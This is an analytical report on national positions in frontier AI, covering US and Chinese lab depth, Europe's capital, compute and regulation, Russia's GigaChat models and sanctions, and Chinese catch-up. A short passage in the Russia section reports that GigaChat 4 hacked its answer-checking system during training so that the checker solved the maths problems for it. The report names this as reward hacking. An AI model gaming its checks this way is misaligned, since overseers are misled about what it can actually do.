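The United States has more laboratories near the top than China, though. In mid-July 2026, six laboratories had a model above 50 points on the Artificial Analysis index, up from two in early June. Four were American (Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta) and two were Chinese (Moonshot and Z.ai). Google, one of Gul's three champions, wasn't among the six. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google.

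One way to measure how secure a lead is would be to count how many American laboratories would have to drop out before a Chinese one came first. In July the answer was two, because Kimi K3 was behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By September it was four. Artificial Analysis had revised its tests in the meantime, which may explain some of the change, but American companies had also released several new models. By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). (Moonshot ranked higher as a laboratory than Kimi K3 did as a model because the leading laboratories each have several strong models.)

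Having many leading laboratories protects a country when they fail independently, but much less when one shock can stop them all. Suppose the United States has three leading laboratories, each with a 30% chance of falling badly behind in a given year, and China has ten, each with a 60% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance that every laboratory falls badly behind is 0.3³, or 2.7%, for the United States and 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, for China. China's group is safer even though each of its laboratories is weaker. Adding a 10% chance of a shock that stops every laboratory in a country at once raises the risks to 12.4% and 10.5%, which removes most of China's relative advantage.

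Tighter chip controls affect every Chinese developer, and a loss of investor confidence would hurt both OpenAI and Anthropic. Having ten laboratories instead of three offers little protection if they all depend on the same chips and funding.

Having many developers also has a drawback when chips are scarce, because each gets fewer. If ten Chinese developers evenly split the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate, each would have 280,000, about a sixth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Publishing models openly reduces duplicated work, since companies can build on their rivals' models, but a very large training run still requires one company to have many chips.

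China's breadth makes it unlikely to fall out of second place but is much less help in reaching first. That breadth may not last. In the third week of November, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, but DeepSeek alone had 53.5% of the top ten's traffic, or 60% of the Chinese share. OhmyNews reports that DeepSeek plans to spend the largest part of its new money on its own gigawatt-scale data centres. That would make it much more like an American laboratory.

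## Why does Europe build so few frontier models?

Europe builds few frontier models mainly because it has no technology giant that can pay for years of training with profits from other businesses, and its start-ups raise too little money to make up for that. The EU's AI Act came too late to be the original cause, though it may make catching up harder. "Europe" here means the European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. They have separate laws and budgets, so comparing them can test some of the usual explanations.

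### The record

Europe releases many AI models, but few of them are notable. Stanford HAI counted one notable model each from France and the United Kingdom in 2025 and none from any other European country. South Korea, which has fewer people than either, had five. Epoch AI's much wider list of documented releases includes 229 models from the United Kingdom and 141 from France by the end of 2025, compared with 1,618 from the United States and 849 from China.

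Europe's best-known independent developer is Mistral, which former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded in Paris in 2023. Mistral released a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026. According to Mistral (2026), the model has 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 52 billion of them for each token. The previous version, from December 2025, had 675 billion parameters.

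Large 4 is a big model but well short of the frontier. It scores 26 points on the current version of the Artificial Analysis index (Artificial Analysis, *Mistral*). When that version came out on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 58 points to Claude Opus 5.5, 57 to GPT-6 Astra and 46 to China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that the preview scored 38 on the older version of the index, the best result from outside the United States and China. That was one point behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and eight behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The same preview scores 25 on the new version. Private test sets or held-out answers now make up 60% of the index, so Mistral's models may do worse on unfamiliar questions, or the new tests may be harder.

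Kimi K3, released 82 days before the Large 4 preview, scored 44 on the older index and was 4.4 months behind American models on the ECI. If the two indexes rank models in roughly the same way, Large 4 was at least seven months behind the American frontier when it appeared, and probably more, because it scored lower than Kimi K3.

### Is Google DeepMind British?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its Californian research group, to form Google DeepMind. The combined laboratory makes the Gemini models, and Hassabis runs it from London. In late November 2026, Gemini models held the top three places in Arena's overall ranking, and no European-owned company was in the top ten.

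National counts give Britain almost no credit for DeepMind's work. Stanford HAI lists that work under Google, which had 12 notable models in 2025, and credits Britain with only one. This suggests that a Google researcher in London normally counts as working for an American institution. If Britain received credit for all 12 Google models, it would have 12 or 13 and rank third in the world. That would be too generous, since many of the people behind Gemini work in California, but a count of one understates the frontier work done in Britain.

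Britain gains skilled jobs, tax revenue and a place where researchers can learn to build frontier models without emigrating. It has also gained scientifically from DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind published more than 200 million of these predictions for free with the European Bioinformatics Institute near Cambridge. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on AlphaFold.

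The British government doesn't control where Google trains Gemini, when it releases a model or who can use it. Google owns the trained parameters and decides how many chips DeepMind gets. Britain's AISI has examined frontier models before release, but through voluntary agreements. British ministers have been able to block foreign takeovers of AI companies on national security grounds since 2022, eight years after Google bought DeepMind.

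Britain might hope to benefit most from DeepMind through former employees who use what they learned there at other companies. But Arthur Mensch left DeepMind to co-found Mistral in France, and Mustafa Suleyman co-founded Inflection AI in California. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had bound some British staff to non-compete agreements lasting up to a year, which makes such moves harder than in California.

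### Less capital, and no rich parents

The best-known account of Europe's position is *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), which Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the European Commission. It puts the EU's share of global funding for AI start-ups at 6%, compared with 61% for the United States and 17% for China.

Mistral has raised at least $3.9 billion over nine rounds, according to VentureBeat, including $830 million of bank debt for data centres. OpenAI raised ten times that total in a single round in 2025.

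Private investment can't be the whole explanation, though. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites private investment in 2024 of $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. China produced 30 notable models in 2025, so Britain would have produced about 15 if output were proportional to private investment, but it produced only one.

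These figures leave out large companies' spending on their own models, which is probably the more important difference. Alibaba made 11 notable models in 2025, more than a third of China's total, and the South Korean electronics group LG made four. Both companies could pay for the models from their other businesses. According to Draghi's report, no EU company worth more than €100 billion has been set up from scratch in the past fifty years.

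Europe has rich companies, such as the German software firm SAP, but they haven't tried to train frontier models. It seems to lack a rich company that already runs huge data centres and consumer services, for which training a model is a natural next step. Google, a Californian company of this kind, bought the British lab DeepMind in 2014.

### Fragmented markets

European start-ups face different languages, company laws and public buyers in each country. Draghi's report found that 40 of the 147 "unicorns" (start-ups worth over $1 billion) founded in the EU between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

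Europe's division into separate legal and language markets explains slow growth better than it explains the lack of models. A developer can sell access to a model across Europe through one API, as OpenAI does. South Korean companies have built large models with a home market far smaller than the EU's, while Britain has a single legal and language market but has not produced an independent rival to OpenAI.

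Fragmentation matters more for government contracts, which can support a young company while its products are still weak. Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion of public AI contracts in Europe between 2013 and 2024, including $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. The American total for the same period was $20.4 billion, but it also includes grants, which makes the gap look larger.

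Mistral's sales have grown quickly despite all this. *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, from the investment research firm Sacra, estimates that Mistral's annual revenue rate reached $400 million in January 2026, 20 times what it was a year earlier. That is still only 2% of the $20 billion Sacra gives for OpenAI in 2025.

### Energy prices

According to Draghi's report, EU companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. This raises the total cost of AI by a smaller proportion, because chips are so expensive.

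Electricity prices affect the cost of computing far too little to explain why the United States had 25 times as many notable models as Europe. Suppose a chip and its share of the data centre cost $40,000 and last five years, or $8,000 a year. If the chip draws 1.1 kilowatts all year, it uses about 9,600 kilowatt-hours, which cost $770 at 8 cents each and $1,930 at 20 cents. The higher price raises the total yearly cost from $8,770 to $9,930, or 13%. That difference could easily decide where a company puts a data centre, and most European AI capacity is in the Nordic countries, where power is cheap.

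A European laboratory could also rent chips in Texas. Google DeepMind's researchers in London can use computing power abroad, so British electricity prices don't determine what they can train.

### Researchers who leave without moving

Researcher migration was roughly in balance across ten European countries in 2025, although Europe had lost many of its top researchers in earlier decades. But migration data don't include researchers who join American companies without leaving Europe, such as those who move from a London university to Google DeepMind or from a Paris start-up to Meta's office there.

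When researchers in Europe work for American-owned laboratories, the effect on European developers is much the same as if the researchers had emigrated, since the developers have to match American pay to hire them. These laboratories may help European developers in the longer run. Mistral's three founders all came from American-owned laboratories, two of them from Meta in Paris.

### Has the AI Act made a difference?

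The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models and comply with copyright law, and they have additional duties for models that pose "systemic risk".

Europe was already far behind when the AI Act came into force. According to Draghi's report, published a month later, about 70% of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States. The gap existed before the Act was drafted, so the Act can't have caused it.

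The AI Index's 2024 edition listed 21 notable models from the EU for 2023, and the next edition listed only three from all of Europe for 2024. The Act may have contributed to this drop, since negotiators agreed it in December 2023 and developers could have cut back in anticipation. But Britain, which has no comparable law, also went from four notable models in 2023 to one in 2025. Different editions also aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI keeps revising its database.

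Comparing countries inside and outside the EU is the closest available test of the Act, and it shows no obvious effect. In 2025 France, an EU member, had one notable model, while outside the EU Britain had one and Switzerland had none. These numbers are too small to rule out an effect. British, Swiss and American developers must also follow the Act if they offer models in the EU, so their countries are not clean control groups.

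The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models didn't stop Mistral from building a much larger one. These rules normally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. At six operations per active parameter per token, Large 4 would pass that threshold after about 32 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a leading model. So Large 4 was probably close to the threshold or above it.

The evidence is better for an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, compared European firms with similar American ones and found that two years after the law took effect, the European firms were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less data processing. The study didn't measure AI development, but its results make it plausible that European regulation as a whole has slowed the growth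 of data-heavy companies. In 2026 the EU postponed several of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which suggests that it thinks the Act went too fast.

### Too little compute, or too little control of it?

Europe has perhaps 3% to 5% of the world's AI computing power, and China has about 10%. Europe's share is a third to a half of China's, but it made only a fifteenth as many notable models as China, so computing power doesn't fully explain the difference.

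Who controls Europe's computing power matters more than how much there is. According to Draghi's report, three American companies have more than 65% of the European cloud market, and the largest European provider has about 2% of the EU market. A chip in a Microsoft data centre in Sweden counts towards Europe's total, but a Paris start-up has to outbid Microsoft's other customers to use it.

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that is 9,500 H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.6% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Large 4 still came within a point of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the older index, which is impressive and suggests that Mistral could do better with more chips. A shortage of compute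 is therefore probably holding Mistral back now, even if that isn't why Europe fell behind. The shortage is partly due to a lack of money, since Nvidia will sell to European companies that can pay.

### What governments are building

European governments have responded mostly by paying for computers. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), set up in 2018, pools money from the EU and member states to buy supercomputers. Stanford HAI counts 44 public or partly public AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from three in 2018, and credits EuroHPC with much of the growth. North America has 41 and China has 85.

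However, Colossus 2, the American site described earlier, has nearly 50 times as much AI computing power as even the largest EuroHPC machine, JUPITER. The German machine opened at Jülich in September 2025 at a cost of about €500 million, including six years of operation.

| Site | Approximate H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol (2025) | 5,400 | 0.5% |
| Alps, Lugano (2024) | 10,800 | 0.9% |
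| JUPITER, Jülich (2025) | 24,000 | 2% |
| Mistral Compute, near Paris (18,000 chips) | 45,000 | 4% |
| One planned EU gigafactory | 100,000 to 250,000 | 9% to 22% |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1.15 million | 100% |

The public machines also serve climate scientists, physicists and many other users, so no AI developer can have one to itself for long. Alps is a partial exception. Swiss universities used it to train Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, which they released in September 2025. Apertus is useful for research but wasn't close to the frontier. Mistral Compute is a private project, which The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* describes as a way for European institutions to avoid American and Chinese cloud providers.

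The EU has two larger programmes. AI factories give start-ups and researchers technical help and access to EuroHPC machines. By October 2025 EuroHPC had chosen 19, and the Commission put the programme's budget at €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. In February 2025 the Commission also proposed a €20 billion fund for four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. If all five used chips as powerful as Mistral's, they would together have about as much computing power as Colossus 2 has today. By the time they open, the largest American sites will be much bigger.

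Britain spent £225 million on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened in July 2025, and plans to spend up to £750 million on another in Edinburgh. In January 2025 the government promised to increase its public AI computing power twentyfold by 2030. Twenty machines like Isambard-AI would provide about 110,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of Colossus 2. The government has set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British companies.

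### Will Europe stay near 5%?

Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's share of world AI computing power will rise from about 5% to 8% in 2028, then fall to slightly above 5% in 2031. That year Europe would have almost 21 GW of the world's roughly 370 GW. France would have 37% of the European total, and Norway and Germany 9% each. Norway is outside the definition of Europe used here, and without it the 2031 share would be almost exactly 5%.

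The European figure comes from adding up known data centres and announced projects. It assumes that companies build most of what they have announced and that governments don't become more ambitious. Some announced projects will surely fail, which would lower the share. Companies will also announce new projects before 2031. Few have announced what they will open five years from now, which could explain why the forecast peaks in 2028.

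Europe 2031 assumes that annual growth in the world total slows from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print advanced chips. If growth slowed less, the same 21 GW would be a smaller share of that total.

Even a stable 5% share would mean a tenfold increase from the 2 GW that Europe 2031 projects for the end of 2026. In its more hopeful scenario, Europe reaches 15%, or around 55 GW. Most of that gain would come from the United States, whose share would fall by about nine percentage points. Chip factories are already running close to full capacity, so Europe could get more chips only by diverting them from elsewhere.

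### ASML and the machines behind the chips

Europe is strongest at the other end of the AI supply chain, in the equipment used to make chips. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which are needed to make all the leading AI chips. These machines print chip patterns onto silicon wafers using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, directed by mirrors from the German company Zeiss.

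Europe makes the EUV lithography machines that AI chipmaking depends on, but most of the money from AI goes to companies further along the supply chain. *Europe 2031* projects that there will be about 700 of these machines by 2031. If they made only AI chips, they could in theory produce enough for 780 to 870 GW of computing between 2026 and 2031, or a little over 1 GW per machine. A standard EUV machine costs around €200 million, while OpenAI's contract with Oracle works out at $67 billion per gigawatt over five years.

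Europe could, in principle, use ASML as leverage. If the Netherlands stopped the company's exports, chipmakers couldn't expand their most advanced production, and their existing machines would gradually become harder to run without ASML's engineers and spare parts. But a ban would not affect AI chips already installed, and it would hurt Europe, which buys its AI chips from the same factories. ASML also makes a crucial part of its light source in San Diego, which gives the US government leverage over the company too. The Netherlands has already restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure.

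ASML has also become one of the main investors in European AI. It led Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025 and became the company's largest shareholder, with a stake of about 11%.

### Build, specialise or secure access?

Europeans disagree about whether they need their own frontier laboratory. Stanford HAI describes AI sovereignty as a state's ability to make independent decisions about how AI systems are developed, used and governed. A country can have some of this ability without building the best models, and the debate is largely about how much of it Europe needs.

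The argument for building frontier models in Europe is that foreign suppliers could cut Europe off or offer it only weaker versions of their models. Cybersecurity already provides an example. In a test where models have to reproduce a real software vulnerability and then fix it, Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0% and 1% because they declined the tasks. In Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, Mistral's Guillaume Lample says that customers sometimes can't use closed models to defend themselves. His colleague Pierre Stock adds that nobody can cut off access to a model once copies of its weights are all over the internet.

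Stock is right, but the same is true of Chinese open-weight models, several of which score higher than Large 4. The case for a European model therefore needs other grounds, such as trust in how the developer trained it or confidence that the developer will release a next version. Those are good reasons for an army or a hospital, though perhaps not for most companies. The French armed forces ministry signed an agreement with Mistral in January 2026.

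The main objection to building frontier models in Europe is cost. OpenAI and Anthropic together lose over $30 billion a year, more than the entire €20 billion gigafactory fund. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimated that a frontier training run in 2030 could need 5 GW of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. Five gigawatts is about a quarter of the computing capacity that *Europe 2031* projects for all of Europe in 2031.

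Specialising is cheaper, and Mistral already has some specialised products for industrial engineering, finance and law. But general models could keep improving and overtake specialised ones. Large 4's results in cybersecurity are already mixed. It had the best score of any model on the vulnerability test, but it scored 50 on the full cyber index, which combines three tests, behind Grok 4.7 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 56 each.

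The remaining option is to negotiate guaranteed access. Belfield proposes a joint public-private project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. Europe could offer money, sites for data centres and ASML's cooperation in return for a share of control. But the United States would have to want partners, and its companies are ahead without them. Europe 2031 argues that owning more computing power would help Europe secure access, because foreign companies and governments would be more reluctant to restrict access for a continent that hosts a large part of the world's AI infrastructure.

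For Europe, matching OpenAI seems less realistic than securing access to the best models while keeping a capable European developer in business. If access to American models stopped, European companies could run Chinese or French open-weight models on their own servers. They would be perhaps six months to a year behind at first, and would fall further behind unless someone kept releasing new weights.

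## Where does Russia stand?

Russia builds its own large language models, but none is near the frontier. The best one is about nine months behind American models by its developer's own test scores, and the true gap is probably a year or more.

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren in Yaroslavl that whoever led in AI would rule the world. On 26 November 2026 he told a Moscow conference that things had changed radically, and that even the latest generation of AI doesn't guarantee technological superiority, according to TASS's *President Putin’s key statements at AI Journey conference*. Pogled.info's *Путин се отказа от прогнозата си от 2017 г* (2026) points out that this view is convenient for a country short of advanced chips. But in the same speech he promised to keep developing "sovereign" Russian models.

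### Counts and rankings

Russia is absent from Stanford HAI's list of places that made notable models in 2025. Epoch AI's much wider count of documented releases may include some Russian models. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) puts Canada fifth in that count, with 125 models by the end of 2025, so Russia had at most 125. For 2026, Akimitsu's provisional list of 23 large models includes at most one Russian model, assuming that the United States and China hold the top two places.

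The next edition of Stanford's list of notable models could well include a Russian one. Experts put the cost of developing GigaChat 4, Russia's newest large model, at 4 to 6 billion roubles ($50 million to $75 million at about 80 roubles to the dollar), according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026). That is probably well above the cost at which a model qualifies, so Russia could join the list without getting any closer to the frontier.

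Russia came 28th of 36 countries in the latest edition of Stanford's composite ranking, the Vibrancy Tool. It was 31st in the older Tortoise index, one place ahead of Estonia, according to Forsal.pl's *Rosyjska odpowiedź na ChatGPT*.

### Who builds Russian models, and from what?

The two main developers are the state-controlled Sber, Russia's largest bank, and the internet company Yandex. Sber makes GigaChat. Yandex made YandexGPT and now has a newer family of models called Alice AI.

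| Model | Released | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | late 2025 | 702 billion | 36 billion | from scratch |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | by July 2026 | 432 billion | 28 billion | probably from scratch |
| GigaChat 4 | 26 November 2026 | probably over 702 billion | – | probably from scratch |
| GigaChat 4 37B | 26 November 2026 | 37 billion | – | from scratch |
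| YandexGPT | in use by mid-2025 | – | – | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 |
| Alice AI LLM | October 2025 | hundreds of billions | – | unnamed open weights |

Vedomosti calls GigaChat 4 the largest Russian model by number of parameters, so it should be bigger than GigaChat 3. According to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026), the model can work by itself for several hours, and developers can use it under the permissive MIT licence.

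Sber's claim to have trained its models from scratch is plausible. *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, by Sber's own programmers at salute-developers, describes GigaChat 3 as trained "without relying on foreign base weights". But its design borrows heavily from Chinese work. *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, the model card for the next version, lists multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving technique that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. ČT24's *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot* may be referring to this kind of borrowing when it reports that even the leading Russian models draw on Western and Chinese templates. Training from scratch also doesn't rule out using a foreign model's answers as training data.

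Yandex took the cheaper approach of building on existing models. Rambler's *Как устроены российские конкуренты ChatGPT* reports that the company built YandexGPT on Qwen2.5, changed most of the original parameters and added large Russian datasets. LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex* reports that the company started Alice AI LLM from open weights, then ran a full round of training on its own data.

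The newest Yandex model in LLM Reference's June 2026 list is Alice AI LLM Flash, released in May. The larger Alice AI LLM costs about $14 for a million input tokens and a million output tokens, more than twice the price of Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. Russian businesses therefore have little financial reason to prefer the Yandex model.

### How good are they?

All the published scores for GigaChat 4 come from Sber. The company compared it with two DeepSeek models, GLM-5.3, Qwen 3.5 and Mistral Large 4, all of which are open. AiF's *GigaChat 4 от Сбера. Модель решает сложные задачи и действует автономно* reports that GigaChat 4 scored 86 in Russian conversation, ahead of Qwen 3.5 with 82 and GLM-5.3 with 73. It tied with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for first place in general tasks, and with V4.1 Flash and Mistral Large 4 in agentic work.

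Sber's comparison left out every closed American model and Moonshot's Kimi models, and the Qwen model it included wasn't Alibaba's latest. It still allows a rough estimate of how far GigaChat 4 was behind the American frontier. Mistral Large 4 was at least seven months behind when its preview came out on 6 October. GigaChat 4 came out seven weeks later, so if the two are equally good, it was at least eight and a half months behind.

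The model card *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* gives Sber's model an average of 60.1 on 15 tests, compared with 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model about seven months older. At least six of the tests are in Russian. Without those six, the gap is wider, with averages of 53.9 and 56.5. GigaChat did worst on Terminal-Bench 2, where a model carries out long tasks on a computer, scoring 13.5 to DeepSeek's 29.2. Sber used the version of V3.2 that answers without extended reasoning, which probably made DeepSeek look weaker than it was.

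DeepSeek itself was months behind the American companies, so GigaChat 3.5 was probably at least a year behind in July. GigaChat 4 is better, but it is unlikely to have closed most of that gap in a few months.

The model card also undermines a claim that Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chairman, made in November 2025. He put GigaChat Ultra Preview on the level of "ChatGPT 5", according to vc.ru's summary of his Reuters interview. The card gives that model's successor, GigaChat 3.1, only 38% against GPT-5 in two comparisons of Russian answers, where 50% would mean equal quality. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, GigaChat 3.1 solved 8.6% of the tasks, while OpenAI had reported 74.9% for GPT-5.

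GigaChat 3.5 wins those Russian comparisons 63% to 70% of the time but solves only 42.6% of the SWE-bench tasks. As with Arena votes, such comparisons can make a weaker model look strong.

There is little independent evidence of how well Russian models perform. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 417*, found that the open GigaChat models of the time did much worse than Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and doubted the "wildly high" scores of the closed ones. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, and relied on Sber's published numbers rather than running tests. As of October 2026, no Russian model had beaten Mistral Large 4 on the independent Artificial Analysis index.

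AiF lists a fault among GigaChat 4's achievements. During training, the model hacked the system that was checking its answers and got that system to solve the maths problems instead. Safety researchers call this reward hacking and try to prevent it because the model is rewarded without learning the skill.

### Chips since 2022

The United States and its allies cut Russia off from advanced chips after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Nvidia stopped selling there in March.

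Russia's best-known AI clusters entered the TOP500 list of supercomputers in November 2021. Yandex's three, Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, have 3,776 of Nvidia's A100 chips between them, and Sber's Christofari Neo has 792. An A100 has about a third of an H100's rated speed, so the four clusters together provide roughly 1,400 H100-equivalents, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

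Smuggled chips probably matter more. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had shipped 1,111 Dell servers worth about $300 million to Russia between April and August. Each server can hold eight top AI chips. If all were full of H100s, this one route supplied nearly 8,900 chips, with six times the computing power of the four clusters and almost as much as Mistral used to train Large 4. The buyers on record were trading companies, so the chips could have gone to many different users.

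Sber almost certainly trained GigaChat 3.5 on chips newer than Nvidia's A100, whether it bought them through intermediaries, rented them abroad or found another manufacturer. According to the model card, Sber trained the model entirely in FP8, an 8-bit number format that the A100's hardware doesn't support. This is evidence against ČT24's suggestion that the quality of Russian models shows Moscow doesn't have Nvidia's most powerful chips.

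Sber wouldn't have needed many chips to train its GigaChat model. If it used 15 trillion tokens, training took 6 × 28 billion × 15 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit speed could do that in about ten weeks. Sanctions that let a few thousand chips through can't stop Russia from training a model like GigaChat, but they can keep it from assembling the hundreds of thousands of chips that frontier developers use.

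Sber concedes that chips are a problem. In February 2025 Vedyakhin said Russian developers were short of computing power, according to Rambler's *В Сбере заявили о способности GigaChat на равных конкурировать с другими нейросетями*. By November he expected the gap with the leaders to grow. The shortage also shows in Sber's plan to send routine questions to GigaChat 4 37B and only hard ones to the large model, which should save computing power, according to iXBT's *Вместо мощного сервера хватит обычного ноутбука* (2026).

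### Money and people

Russia's national project for the data economy has about 1 trillion roubles of federal money for 2025 to 2030, of which 70 billion is for AI, according to Ukraina.ru's *Как России построить "суверенный интеллект"* (2026). The AI share is roughly $900 million. Anthropic raised about fourteen times as much in a single funding round in 2025.

Sber can fund its AI models from its own profits, while European start-ups have no rich parent company to fund theirs. It made a profit of about 1.6 trillion roubles in 2024, and GigaChat 4 cost less than half a per cent of that, if the experts' estimate is right. Sber could afford a much more expensive model, but it is short of chips and may also doubt that the investment would pay off. Vedyakhin argues that Russia is immune to an AI bubble because it hasn't invested too much, and Putin warned in November that banks lending to giant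 AI projects may not get their money back, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026).

The war also drove specialists away. In December 2022 Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, estimated that about 100,000 IT workers, a tenth of the IT workforce, had left the country that year, and that 80% of them still worked for Russian companies. This government estimate covers all IT workers, and it is unclear how many of those who left were AI researchers.

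Russia lost part of Yandex when the company split up. Its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business in July 2024 for 475 billion roubles, but kept a data centre in Finland and about 1,300 employees. The parent, now called Nebius, rents out AI chips. In 2025 it signed a contract with Microsoft worth $17.4 billion, nearly 20 times Russia's six-year federal AI budget.

### The national strategy

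Putin approved Russia's first national AI strategy in October 2019, with goals for 2030. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Putin to Boost AI Work in Russia to Fight ‘Dangerous’ Western Monopoly* (2023) reported his warning about Western dominance of the field. A revision in February 2024 added Russian generative models and computing power to the strategy.

Most changes since then have concerned who is in charge. In November 2025 Putin ordered a new headquarters for the AI industry because the existing centre under the digital ministry was too weak to manage it, according to KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025). In February 2026 he created a presidential commission whose members include the defence minister, the head of the FSB security service and Sber's chief executive, according to Infobae's *Putin nombró al jefe del FSB, al ministro de Defensa* (2026).

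The government was also ordered to approve a national AI plan by 1 June 2026, according to CNews's *Путин поручил создать национальный план развития и внедрения ИИ в России* (2026). In November Putin was still proposing to approve a national plan, along with a strategy extended to 2036, so the first plan was probably late or inadequate.

Full independence has proved unrealistic. A draft law of March 2026 would have required developers of sovereign models to train them only on Russian data. Large companies objected that nobody could build a complete language model that way, and the government gave in. A milder law on supporting AI took effect on 26 July.

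Russia's official aim is now to use AI widely. The strategy's target is for AI to add more than 11 trillion roubles to Russia's GDP by 2030, and companies could achieve much of that with other countries' models. The official claims about Russian models are harder to support. Regnum's *Наш ценностный код* (2026), a pro-government report, puts Russia among the few countries with models of their own. Vedyakhin counts seven such countries, but the seven places on Stanford's list don't include Russia.

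### China and the BRICS countries

At the end of 2024 Putin announced an AI alliance with partners from the BRICS group of large emerging economies, and ordered the government and Sber to work more closely with China on AI. These agreements cover research and links between national associations, but don't give Russia a supply of chips, which China needs for itself.

China helps Russia more through its open-weight models, which Russia can use without an agreement. Russian companies run Qwen and DeepSeek on their own servers, according to ČT24. Qwen 3.5 scored 82 to GigaChat 4's 86 in Sber's own test, so Forsal.pl's early 2025 judgment that Qwen was practically useless in Russian is out of date.

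Putin's main worry about foreign AI is that someone abroad could shut it off. Open weights largely remove that risk for Russia, as they do for Europe. He also worries that foreign models spread foreign values without users noticing. Downloading Chinese weights doesn't solve that problem, because China requires its models to follow "core socialist values".

### AI weapons don't need frontier models

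A country can use AI in war without building frontier models. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that uses AI to find targets by itself. It reported that the drone ran on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module that fits in one hand and draws at most about 60 watts. Recognising a vehicle from the air takes a small, specialised model, which one module can run. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so its account needs some caution, but it published photographs of the parts.

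The drone had an American processor on a Chinese circuit board, which is far from the self-reliance Putin asked for. At a Kremlin meeting in April 2026 that linked AI to national defence, he said he wanted Russia to develop and train its models without foreign software libraries, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026).

General-purpose models matter more for hacking than for drones. There too, Russia can use what others build, including open-weight models such as Kimi K3.

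## How do Chinese developers keep up with less computing power?

Chinese developers stay within six to seven months of the frontier largely because catching up takes less computing power than leading. They reuse methods that already work, design models that need less computation, and train on the outputs of American models (distillation). The best-known estimate is that distillation halves the gap, but that estimate depends on several uncertain assumptions.

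### Converting a compute ratio into months

The top American laboratories can use roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk. How long a lead this should give them depends on how fast "effective compute" grows. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A training method that gives the same result with a third of the operations triples effective compute on the same chips.

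Suppose the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. The leader was at the follower's present level L years ago, where:

g^L = R, so L = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

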